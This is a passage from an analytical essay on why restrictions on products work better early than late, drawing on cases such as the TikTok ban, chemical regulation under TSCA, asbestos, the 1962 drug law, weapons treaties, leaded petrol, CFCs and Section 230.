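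Pew Research Center polls suggest that public support for a TikTok ban was falling even before the law passed. In March 2023, 50 percent of American adults supported a ban and 22 percent opposed it. Support fell to 38 percent that autumn and 32 percent in the summer of 2024. In early 2025, 34 percent supported a ban, 32 percent opposed it and the rest were unsure. Support for Stockholm's charge also fell as its introduction approached, but TikTok's users were never without the app long enough to get used to its absence.

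Between 2023 and 2025, support for a TikTok ban fell from 19 to 12 percent among the app's users and from 60 to 45 percent among people who did not use it, so growing dependence does not explain much of the fall. Support among Republicans fell from 60 to 39 percent. Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, came out against a ban in 2024 and promised to save the app. Many people were probably following a politician they trusted.

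The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok stopped working in the United States the following evening and came back about half a day later, after Trump promised a reprieve. On taking office he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the delay several times. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American app to a joint venture led by American and other investors, and kept a stake of just under 20 percent. The law changed who owned TikTok a year late, and users lost access only during the initial outage.

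Culpepper and Thelen's idea of platform power fits only part of the TikTok case. Loyal users did not stop Congress from passing the law, and their phone calls may even have annoyed some members into supporting it. Their loyalty may have mattered more when it came to enforcement, since a president who shut down the app would have taken the blame. But Trump also credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, and one of ByteDance's large investors was a major Republican donor, so there is no way to tell how much users influenced enforcement.

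A majority in Gothenburg voted against a restriction but could not stop it. In the United States, only a third of adults opposed a TikTok ban, but one official who agreed with them could suspend the law. An explanation of why late restrictions fail therefore has to identify who can block them, because the number of people who would be sorry to lose the product does not reliably predict the outcome.

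### Users who would pay for everyone to quit

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether people who use a product for hours a day would oppose a restriction on it. Their experiment studied TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists would normally take these sums as evidence that the apps make their users better off. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that also included other students at their university. On average, users would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to be off TikTok, and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram.

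The two answers are consistent if being the only one left out is worse than either alternative. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −$28, and quitting alone is worth −$87, a further loss of $59. Each student is therefore better off staying on the app as long as the others do, even though the average student would prefer that nobody had it. The app's existence made 64 percent of TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap.

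Loss aversion could explain why people ask for more money to give up an account than they would pay to get one, but not why they would pay to lose it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use a product heavily and find it hard to leave, yet still wish to be rid of it. Some of their dependence on such a product exists only because other people use it, and a rule that applies to everyone would remove that part.

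The student study is weaker evidence that users would vote for a ban. Only 12 percent of the adult TikTok users in Pew's 2025 poll supported one, far below the 64 percent of student users who would have been better off without the app. Adults may value the app differently from students, who particularly worry about being left out of campus life. People may also accept a four-week break they have agreed to but object when a government imposes a permanent one, particularly for national security reasons unrelated to their own complaint. Some students may also have answered according to who they would like to be.

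A ban also frees people from the trap only if most others obey it. Suppose the $87 cost of being left out falls in proportion to the share of other students still on TikTok. If 20 percent evade the ban, a student who obeys it loses about $17, less than the $28 lost when everybody uses the app. If 40 percent evade it, the student loses about $35 and would be better off without the ban. The break-even point is about 32 percent for TikTok but only about 18 percent for Instagram, because users would gain less if Instagram disappeared. Age limits on social media, such as Australia's, have the same problem, since a teenager who obeys gains little if most classmates still have accounts.

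## Laws that treat old and new products differently

Road charges and phone apps differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much timing mattered. Some American laws allow a closer comparison, because one agency applies the same statute to products already in use and to products not yet sold. Most of these laws set stricter rules for new products, as we would expect if dependence makes restriction harder. But legislators wrote much of the difference into the statutes, so we also have to ask why they did.

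### Screening and standard setting

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes two ways of regulating a hazard. Under standard setting, a company can operate as it chooses until an agency orders it to change. Under screening, the company needs permission before it starts. Huber found that Congress generally set standards for old risks and screened new ones. For example, regulators set standards for coal-fired power stations and workplace chemicals, but screened nuclear power stations and new food additives.

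The two systems put the burden of proof on different parties. An agency that sets standards has to show that a hazard is serious enough to justify the rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the safety agency had not shown that the limit would reduce a significant risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, can refuse a new food additive if the maker has not proved it safe. Uncertainty about whether a product is dangerous therefore keeps new products off the market but not old ones.

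Screening also makes the company pay for the evidence. In Huber's example, a pesticide needs $20 million of tests but would earn its maker only $19 million, so the maker will never submit it for review, even if it is completely safe. Delay hurts a company waiting for permission, because it loses sales while its patent runs down. But a company facing a new standard saves money until the agency acts, and can hire lawyers to prolong the delay.

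Laws on old risks also usually limit how much an agency can make an industry spend. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that, by the agency's estimate, would leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease. The law required only a "feasible" limit, and a stricter one would have cost the industry too much.

Huber doubted that this double standard arose because regulators know less about new risks, since they lacked information even about asbestos and wood fires. Huber found Robert Crandall's theory, that the old industrial states had more power in Congress than the growing southern ones, somewhat more convincing. Huber's own explanation was that Congress thinks it is cheaper to keep a new risk out than to remove an old one. When an agency restricts an old product, companies have to pay for the change and consumers lose something they are used to. When it excludes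 a new product, companies avoid the field, and the consumers who would have benefited "don't know it".

### The cost of keeping new products out

Huber thought Congress was wrong about how much is lost when new products are restricted. In the worked example of an early ban, the lost benefit B counts whether or not anyone complains about it. Huber pointed to new medicines, which American regulators often licensed years after other countries did. A patient whom a drug would have saved may die during the delay without ever having heard of the drug.

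Most new products replace old ones, so excluding a new product can leave people using a more dangerous one. Suppose an old solvent kills 10 of every million people who use it, and a new one would kill 4. If a regulator approves only products that kill fewer than 2 per million, it will reject the new solvent, and 6 more of every million users will die than if they had switched to the new one.

In 1983 the law often prevented agencies from comparing a new product's risks with those of the older product it could replace. The FDA had to decide whether the sweetener aspartame was safe, and could not approve it just for being safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act. The FDA also banned a plastic drinks bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. Before plastic bottles arrived, exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year,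 but the FDA had no power to take this into account.

Regulating a technology early makes its benefits and risks harder to estimate. People who wanted to ban vaccination in the nineteenth century could hardly have foreseen the eradication of smallpox. Regulators can also easily overestimate a risk when there are no victims to count. Huber worried that strict rules could make this worse, because the public would see them, conclude that the product must be dangerous, and ask for stricter ones.

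Huber proposed that a single agency regulate all products that do the same job, and judge each new product against the one it would replace. That seems sensible for solvents and sweeteners, but it is less useful for a technology that has no clear predecessor or that people would use in addition to what they already have. Huber's claim that new products are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace" is too strong. Leaded petrol replaced petrol without lead, and doctors prescribed thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, as a safer alternative to older sedatives. Some new products are clearly safer, though, and that is enough for the objection to hold.

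### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals that other laws had missed. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and companies could keep selling them without review. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days beforehand, and could then go ahead unless the agency intervened.

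*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the results. In 25 years, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals, reviewed about 2 percent of them internally, and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Over the same period, it had reviewed more than 40,000 submissions for new chemicals, about 20,000 of which later went into production. By GAO's narrower count of 32,000 new chemicals, the reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500, or about 11 percent.

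On those figures, the EPA acted on one new chemical in nine and one existing chemical in 12,400. The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because most of the action on new chemicals was mild:

- Companies withdrew more than 1,600 chemicals, sometimes after the EPA said it planned to impose controls.
- The EPA issued orders for more than 1,200, requiring protective measures at work or tests once production reached a certain volume.
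- For about 570, companies had to notify the EPA again before any significant new use.
- The EPA restricted four by formal rule.

The EPA therefore used formal rules against four new chemicals and five existing ones. The count of five overstates the agency's willingness to act, because the act itself required it to regulate one of them, the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. Nearly all of the gap between new and existing chemicals comes from milder measures, most of which the EPA could not impose on existing chemicals.

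The legal tests also differed. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) explains that the EPA could limit a poorly understood new chemical if it "may present" an unreasonable risk. To restrict an existing chemical, the agency had to find that the chemical presented or would present such a risk, choose the least burdensome measure that would address the risk, and support the rule with substantial evidence. Getting that evidence was difficult because a rule requiring companies to test an existing chemical took two to ten years to complete.

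Officials told GAO that when the EPA asked for tests on a new chemical, companies often abandoned it if they were unsure of the demand. Huber's pesticide company would have done the same. The maker of an established chemical already has sales that could pay for the tests, or for lawyers to contest them. A withdrawal does not mean the chemical was dangerous, so the 1,600 withdrawals may include useful products that would have done no harm.

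The EPA sometimes dealt with this problem sensibly in its orders. It let a company start small and postponed the tests until production reached a level where the agency estimated that profits would cover their cost. The company agreed to this threshold before it earned much from the chemical, although the EPA still had to enforce it later.

The reviews of new chemicals also relied on weak data. Only about 15 percent of companies' notices included any health or safety tests, because the act didn't require them. The EPA instead predicted a chemical's effects from those of chemicals with similar structures. In 2001, PPG Industries checked the predictions for one class of chemicals and found them highly accurate for harm to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for the growth of algae. The EPA believed its methods were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. But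 after the review, a company could usually expand production or find new uses without telling the agency.

*GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (Black, 2005) quotes Karen Florini, a lawyer at the campaign group Environmental Defense, calling it "scandalous" that companies could sell new chemicals without any actual data. Charles Auer, who ran the EPA's programme, replied that tests would cost about $250,000 per chemical before a company knew whether it would sell, and that this could hold back better chemicals.

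Huber counted the act as a screening law, but this evidence suggests it was a weak one, since new chemicals were allowed by default and their makers did not have to prove anything. The record is good evidence that an agency finds it easier to act on new products, but not that the agency chose the right ones.

### Asbestos

The EPA's most ambitious attempt to restrict an existing product was its ban on asbestos. The agency began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies of the health risks and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but held that the EPA had not shown a ban to be the least burdensome solution. In their view, the agency should have started with the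 mildest option and worked out the costs and benefits of each option. They added that the agency "bears a tough burden" when it bans a product that has no substitute.

The court upheld the ban only for uses of asbestos that were not under way at the time, according to *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026). The ruling is close to an experiment because the substance, the rule and the judges were the same for old and new products. Companies could keep selling the asbestos gaskets and brake parts already on the market, but they could not introduce products that nobody was making. The statute required the EPA to consider costs, and these are almost zero when the banned product doesn't exist.

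After this defeat, the EPA stopped trying to ban existing chemicals. American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits by sick workers were a large part of the reason. As Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the Fifth Circuit had itself opened the way for these lawsuits in 1973. Liability is a late and slow form of control because courts award damages only after someone has been hurt, but it doesn't require an agency to show that a ban is the mildest remedy.

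### The 2016 reform and the position in 2026

Congress rewrote the act in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test, told the EPA to assess risk without considering cost, set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, and let the agency order tests without first making a rule. It also required the EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical before anyone could manufacture it.

The chemical industry supported the reform, although it had a great deal to lose from stricter rules. Bergeson and Engler, who work for a law firm that represents chemical companies, think it did so mainly because states had begun to pass their own chemical laws. A company that sells nationwide may prefer one strict federal rule to many different state rules. People's dependence on chemicals therefore gave the industry a reason to want the rules settled, as well as a reason to resist restriction.

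By spring 2026 the EPA had completed evaluations of 15 existing chemicals and issued final rules on five, all of which were challenged in court. Five rules in ten years is four times the earlier pace of five in forty years, but still very few. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for both existing and new chemicals, and that officials mainly blamed a staff shortage.

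The reform also made the rules for new chemicals stricter. Bergeson and Engler report that the EPA now restricts 85 percent of them, compared with about 24 percent before 2016. The 24 percent figure is more than twice GAO's 11 percent, presumably because Bergeson and Engler count restrictions differently. Decisions fell from over 700 a year to 185, and the average review takes 512 days. They also report that companies submit fewer new chemicals and prefer to launch them in Europe. If those chemicals would have replaced more dangerous ones, this is the harm Huber predicted.

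In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out one of the five rules, on the solvent methylene chloride. According to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the rule had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses, and the court wanted evidence of unreasonable risk for each use. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the EPA must still support its rules with substantial evidence, a more demanding standard than most federal agencies face. That standard was one of the two obstacles that defeated the asbestos ban in 1991, and Congress had removed only the other one.

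In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some users years to phase it out. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The court did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough. The EPA took 45 years to reach the final rule, and by then few companies still needed asbestos.

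Congress may change the law again. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

An exemption can also keep old equipment in use longer. Suppose an old power plant costs $50 million a year to run, and a new one would cost $45 million a year, including construction. The owner would replace the old plant. But if a clean-air rule adds $10 million a year to the cost of the new plant and exempts the old one, the owner will keep the old one.

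The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. It required the EPA to set national emission standards for new plants and left most of the regulation of existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added a permit system called New Source Review, which required modern pollution controls on new plants and on old plants that underwent a major modification. Legislators expected the old plants to wear out and close. Many owners instead kept repairing them, and argued with the EPA for decades about whether the work was routine maintenance or a major modification.

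In 1993, the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that regulation had raised the average age of generating equipment at 44 private electricity companies by a little over three years. Their data covered 1969 to 1983. They did not find that this ageing had significantly increased emissions. However, many of the exempt plants were still fairly young in 1983, so the effect over the plants' whole lives could be larger.

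Many of these plants were still running in 2010. A 2012 GAO report found that generating units from 1978 or earlier produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide. They emitted more than three times as much sulphur dioxide per unit of electricity as newer units. We can't attribute all of this to the exemption. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected, coal was cheap, and the companies cancelled many planned nuclear plants, all of which would have kept old coal plants open anyway.

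Congress eventually restricted the old plants too, two decades after the rule for new ones. In 1990 it capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and required companies to hold a permit for each ton. It gave most of the permits to existing plants for free, which in effect compensated the owners for accepting the cap. By 2010 emissions had fallen by about two-thirds, partly because of later rules.

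### Old drugs after the 1962 law

American drug law, by contrast, made the sellers of old products prove that those products worked. Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it was effective. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required proof of effectiveness both for new drugs and for those the FDA had cleared since 1938. It gave makers of the already cleared drugs two years to prepare.

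The FDA did not have enough staff to review thousands of drugs, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to do it. Expert panels finished their reports in 1969, and the FDA then had to act on them. By the FDA's count in 1984, the review had covered 3,443 products. It had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective, and 167 were still pending, 22 years after the law passed.

Makers of ineffective drugs fought to keep them on the market. Upjohn went to court to save Panalba, a best-selling combination of two antibiotics that the experts thought no better than one of them alone, and lost in 1970. Public health groups sued because the FDA was taking so long, and in 1972 a judge ordered the agency to follow a timetable. The following year the Supreme Court held that the FDA could withdraw a drug without a full hearing if its maker had no proper trials to offer. A hearing for each drug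 could have prolonged the review by decades.

The law was less effective against drugs from before 1938, most of which were exempt. Some, including the gout treatment colchicine, were still sold without approval in the 2000s. A company ran new trials of colchicine and won approval for its version in 2009, and the FDA then ordered unapproved versions off the market. The price rose from about 9 cents a pill to nearly $5, and the company profited at the expense of patients who had depended on the cheaper versions.

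The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year also fell by more than half from the decade before 1962 to the decade after. The decline had begun before the law, and new drugs became scarcer in other countries too, so the law was probably responsible for only part of it. But any useful drug that companies abandoned because of the cost of trials is one of the invisible losses Huber described.

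### Dependence or wording

The FDA found almost a third of the old drugs it reviewed ineffective, whereas the EPA restricted fewer than one in 10,000 old chemicals. Companies earned revenue from both, and doctors and patients relied on their drugs at least as much as factories relied on their solvents. The most obvious legal difference is that drugmakers had to prove their drugs worked, while the EPA had to prove a chemical was dangerous. This suggests that the wording of the law matters a great deal, even when people already depend on the products.

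Comparing the drug and chemical laws probably exaggerates the effect of wording, though. Patients lose little when an ineffective drug disappears, especially if their doctor can prescribe another, and many of the 62,000 chemicals may be harmless. The FDA also had far fewer products to examine. Comparing the chemical law before and after 2016 is better, because the agency and the industry stayed the same. The easier wording may have quadrupled the number of rules on existing chemicals, but a very large gap remained between old and new chemicals. The shortage of staff explains some of that gap, and the lawsuits against all five rules suggest that dependence on the chemicals explains some of it too.

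The two causes are hard to separate completely, because when a law takes account of costs, people's dependence on a product makes it legally harder to restrict. Suppose two chemicals would each do $30 million of harm. Replacing the established one would cost its users $50 million, while keeping the new one off the market would cost $5 million in lost benefits. An agency that judges both by the same test of costs and benefits will ban only the new one, entirely because of switching costs. A law that sets different burdens of proof for old and new products goes further, because it favours the old product even when the expected costs and harms are the same.

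Dependence probably also influenced the wording. GAO's 1994 report traces the strict tests to Congress's concern about the cost to industry, and to a belief that companies have a right to make chemicals unless the government can justify stopping them. That belief protects new chemicals as much as old ones, so it may explain why Congress didn't require companies to test new ones, but it cannot explain why the EPA needed stronger proof against old ones. Concern about cost can explain that difference, because banning an established chemical could close factories.

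Another possible reason for exempting old chemicals is that the EPA could not have reviewed them all. In the early 1990s it was reviewing about 100 a year, and at that pace 62,000 would take 620 years. But while a backlog is a reason to make chemicals wait their turn, it doesn't justify demanding more evidence against the ones being reviewed.

Established industries may have wanted the Clean Air Act to set strict rules for new plants as well as exempt their existing ones. The economist Peter Pashigian studied congressional votes on rules that limited new pollution in places with clean air. Support came disproportionately from the older industrial north, which stood to lose factories to the south and west. This voting pattern fits Crandall's theory and is an example of a concentrated interest using an early rule against its competitors.

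Legislators can apply the same rules to old and new products even when an industry is large and well established. Since 2007 the European Union has required companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it and supply safety data, whether the chemical is old or new. It gave companies until 2018 to register the last of the old ones. Supplying data is much cheaper than giving up a product, which probably made the law easier to pass than bans would have been.

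The drug law and the European chemical law both gave existing products a deadline, whereas the original Toxic Substances Control Act let them stay on sale indefinitely. Recent AI laws also contain transition periods for systems already on the market. If investors believe a deadline will hold, a company's price should already reflect the cost of meeting it, as in Tullock's theory. An exemption with no end date gives investors no reason to expect that cost, and it gives owners a reason to keep old plants running and old products on sale.

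## Case histories of early and late restriction

Most restrictions can't be compared as closely as those on old and new chemicals. Weapons come closest, because governments have negotiated over several of them under one treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When those talks began, no army had used blinding lasers, but armies had already laid millions of landmines. Autonomous weapons are only now coming into use. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

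### Lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that governments declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. According to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), a few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts to establish what the lasers could do, but for years its main problem was indifference.

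By January 1995 the United States was the only country openly against a ban on blinding laser weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, it had sent two laser systems to the Gulf War but had not used them. That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, and an American company was about to make a rifle-mounted one for the US Army. The proposal for a ban had failed earlier, when the weapons seemed imaginary. Doswald-Beck thought the two products helped the campaign because officials could no longer believe the weapons were far off. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. The Pentagon changed its position on 1 September, and the treaty's members adopted the ban on 13 October.

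The Pentagon gave up very little, because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. They could also still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, which, as Scharre and Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), has a similar effect on the battlefield.

The 1995 conference was mainly about landmines, but it adopted the laser ban without finishing its work on mines, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. This looks like good evidence that an unused weapon is easier to ban, although mines were also far more useful to armies than blinding lasers. In 1997, the governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated one outside the convention, where no single country could stop them. By 2022, 164 countries had joined, and governments had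 destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, joined when an invasion seemed unlikely. They have since left because they no longer thought so and wanted the weapon back.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, since 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

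Activists say armed drones have already chosen their own targets in a few conflicts, but armies do not yet use such autonomous weapons widely. Although armies depend little on these weapons, restricting them has been hard because the strongest military powers expect to want them. Sympathy for the country using them can also make restriction harder. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons against Russia.

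### Supersonic airliners

In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether people would put up with sonic booms. After more than 1,200 booms, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, against the wishes of Boeing, its unions and President Nixon. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian planes from flying faster than sound over land. No American airline had a supersonic plane at the time, and Concorde did not carry paying passengers until 1976.

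The FAA's ban was strict and lasted more than 50 years, but it limited speed rather than the noise people objected to. A manufacturer that built a quiet supersonic plane still could not have flown it from New York to Los Angeles. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test plane faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise standard instead.

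It is hard to say how much supersonic travel the ban prevented. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and they burned so much fuel that few passengers could afford the fares. This suggests that airlines would have bought few supersonic planes even without the ban. But the ban also closed many of the routes on which a better plane could have earned money, so it may have caused some of the weak demand.

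### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, for fear of creating dangerous bacteria. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976. Researchers who ignored them could lose their NIH funding.

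The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. This is close to what Collingridge recommended. Scientists accepted a restriction with few drawbacks when they knew little, and removed most of it after years of work had produced no sign of the feared harm.

The relaxation also came as people began to depend on the research. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976 and had bacteria making human insulin two years later. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The rules would have been relaxed at about the same time whether the cause was growing commercial interest or growing knowledge. The safety record makes knowledge the better explanation, but critics could fairly object that the scientists judging the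 danger also wanted to do the experiments.

The pause was easy to organise because few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on the same funder, and Berg's group asked only for a delay of months. A request for a permanent ban would probably have met much more resistance.

### Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals

American officials had an early chance to stop leaded petrol. It went on sale in 1923, and in October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales in 1925. But after studying the fuel for a few months, a government committee found no good grounds for prohibition, and sales resumed in 1926. Hardly any drivers depended on the fuel yet, but the companies behind it, which included General Motors and Standard Oil, were already powerful, and nobody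 had shown that small amounts of lead in the air harmed the public.

By 1970 almost all American petrol contained lead. Clean-air rules then gave carmakers a reason to want lead removed, because it ruins the catalytic converters they needed to clean up exhaust. The EPA made large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from 1974. Ethyl, the main producer of the lead additive, sued over a separate limit on lead in the remaining fuel and lost in 1976. Old cars could keep using leaded petrol until they wore out, so drivers did not have to replace them early.

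Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell along with lead in petrol, which gave regulators unusually clear evidence of the link. In 1985 the EPA ordered a further 91 percent cut in the lead allowed in petrol, and let refineries that moved quickly sell credits to slower ones. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021. A few producers resisted the phase-out to the end, including Innospec, the last major manufacturer of the lead additive, which admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq.

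People depended even more widely on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978, but producers opposed wider limits, and substitutes for the other uses were expensive or undeveloped. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol two years later to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s.

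DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. It also expected to sell the substitutes, probably at higher prices. It began supporting international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. A company that sold only CFCs might have fought the limits much harder.

The protocol is also a successful adaptive rule. Its members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without every parliament having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund to help pay for the change. Chesterman cites the protocol as an example of swift action and calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. It has clearly succeeded, but the treaty was signed 13 years after the warning,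 which does not seem swift. The rule became stricter because substitutes kept improving, which made compliance cheaper as the deadlines approached.

### Holiday lets and teenagers' accounts

In 2010 New York State banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days, but thousands of hosts ignored the law. By August 2023 Airbnb had about 22,000 short-term listings in New York City. The city then began to enforce a new law that Airbnb had challenged in court without success. It required hosts to register and, more importantly, barred platforms from processing bookings for unregistered hosts. Within a few months Airbnb's short-term listings had fallen by more than 80 percent, although many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more.

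New York City's basic restriction on short-term rentals of whole apartments was over ten years old before it became effective. That happened when the city could enforce it against a few companies, even though far more people depended on the rentals by then. Airbnb earned about $85 million from the city in 2022, roughly 1 percent of its revenue, while hotels and their workers' union had a great deal to gain from the law. Most of Airbnb's guests could not vote in New York, which weakened the platform power that Culpepper and Thelen describe. The law has not clearly made housing cheaper, so it may have been easy to enforce without achieving its main purpose.

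Australia restricted children's access to social media when nearly all those affected already used it. A government survey found that 96 percent of children aged 10 to 15 had used it. Parliament passed a minimum age of 16 in November 2024, about a week after the bill was introduced, and the law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children off face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Technology companies opposed the bill, and Reddit later challenged the law in court. But about three-quarters of adults supported it in polls, and the users who would lose most were too young to vote.

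In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, or accounts they no longer used. The figure shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because some may have opened new accounts with a false age.

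### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European Union governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998, when farmers in the United States were rapidly adopting them but very few European farmers grew any. Seed companies and the American government objected, and in 2006 the World Trade Organization found that the EU had caused undue delay. The EU had resumed some approvals by then, but since 2015 it has let each member country ban cultivation, and more than half have done so. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize found mainly in Spain.

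The EU is strict about growing GM crops, which few Europeans depend on, but lenient about importing them for animal feed, which a large industry depends on. Livestock farmers feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it GM, and the EU regularly approves new varieties for import. Its safety assessors find these crops safe to eat, and some of the objections to growing them concern the effects on nearby fields, which may explain part of the difference.

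In 2011 Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading calculated that Europe's restrictions on GM crops were costing its farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year. Even the higher figure was under 0.3 percent of EU farm output. In 2022 Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated that wider use of GM crops in Europe could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5 percent of the EU's farm emissions. Most of this reduction would come from higher European yields, which would ease the pressure to clear land elsewhere.

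Critics doubt that yields would rise so much. A 2014 review by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops raised yields by 22 percent on average, but the gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers have fewer other ways to control pests. Jack Heinemann and colleagues found that maize yields in western Europe had kept pace with American ones without GM crops. We can't tell from that comparison what yields Europe would have had with GM crops, but it makes a very large loss less likely. The estimates all leave out crops that companies never developed because they could not sell the seed in Europe, and the absence of those crops may be the largest loss.

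### Section 230

Early permission can last as long as an early ban. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, worried that companies would respond by not moderating at all. They wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally bars treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The House approved their amendment by 420 votes to 4, and it became law in February 1996, when fewer than a quarter of American adults used the internet.

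The act also restricted indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down most of those restrictions in 1997 because they violated free speech, but it left the permission in place. An appeals court interpreted the permission broadly later that year, and companies such as Facebook and YouTube grew under its protection. Both President Trump and President Biden have called for its repeal, but Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, for content connected with sex trafficking.

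The law has probably survived partly because companies depend on it, since one that hosts billions of posts could not check them all for libel. Its critics are also divided. Many Republicans think platforms remove too much, while many Democrats think they remove too little, so a majority can favor changing the law without agreeing on how. The law may also have survived because it has done more good than harm. Its age is good evidence that early permission lasts, but not that Congress made a mistake.

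### Replacing encryption that nobody defends

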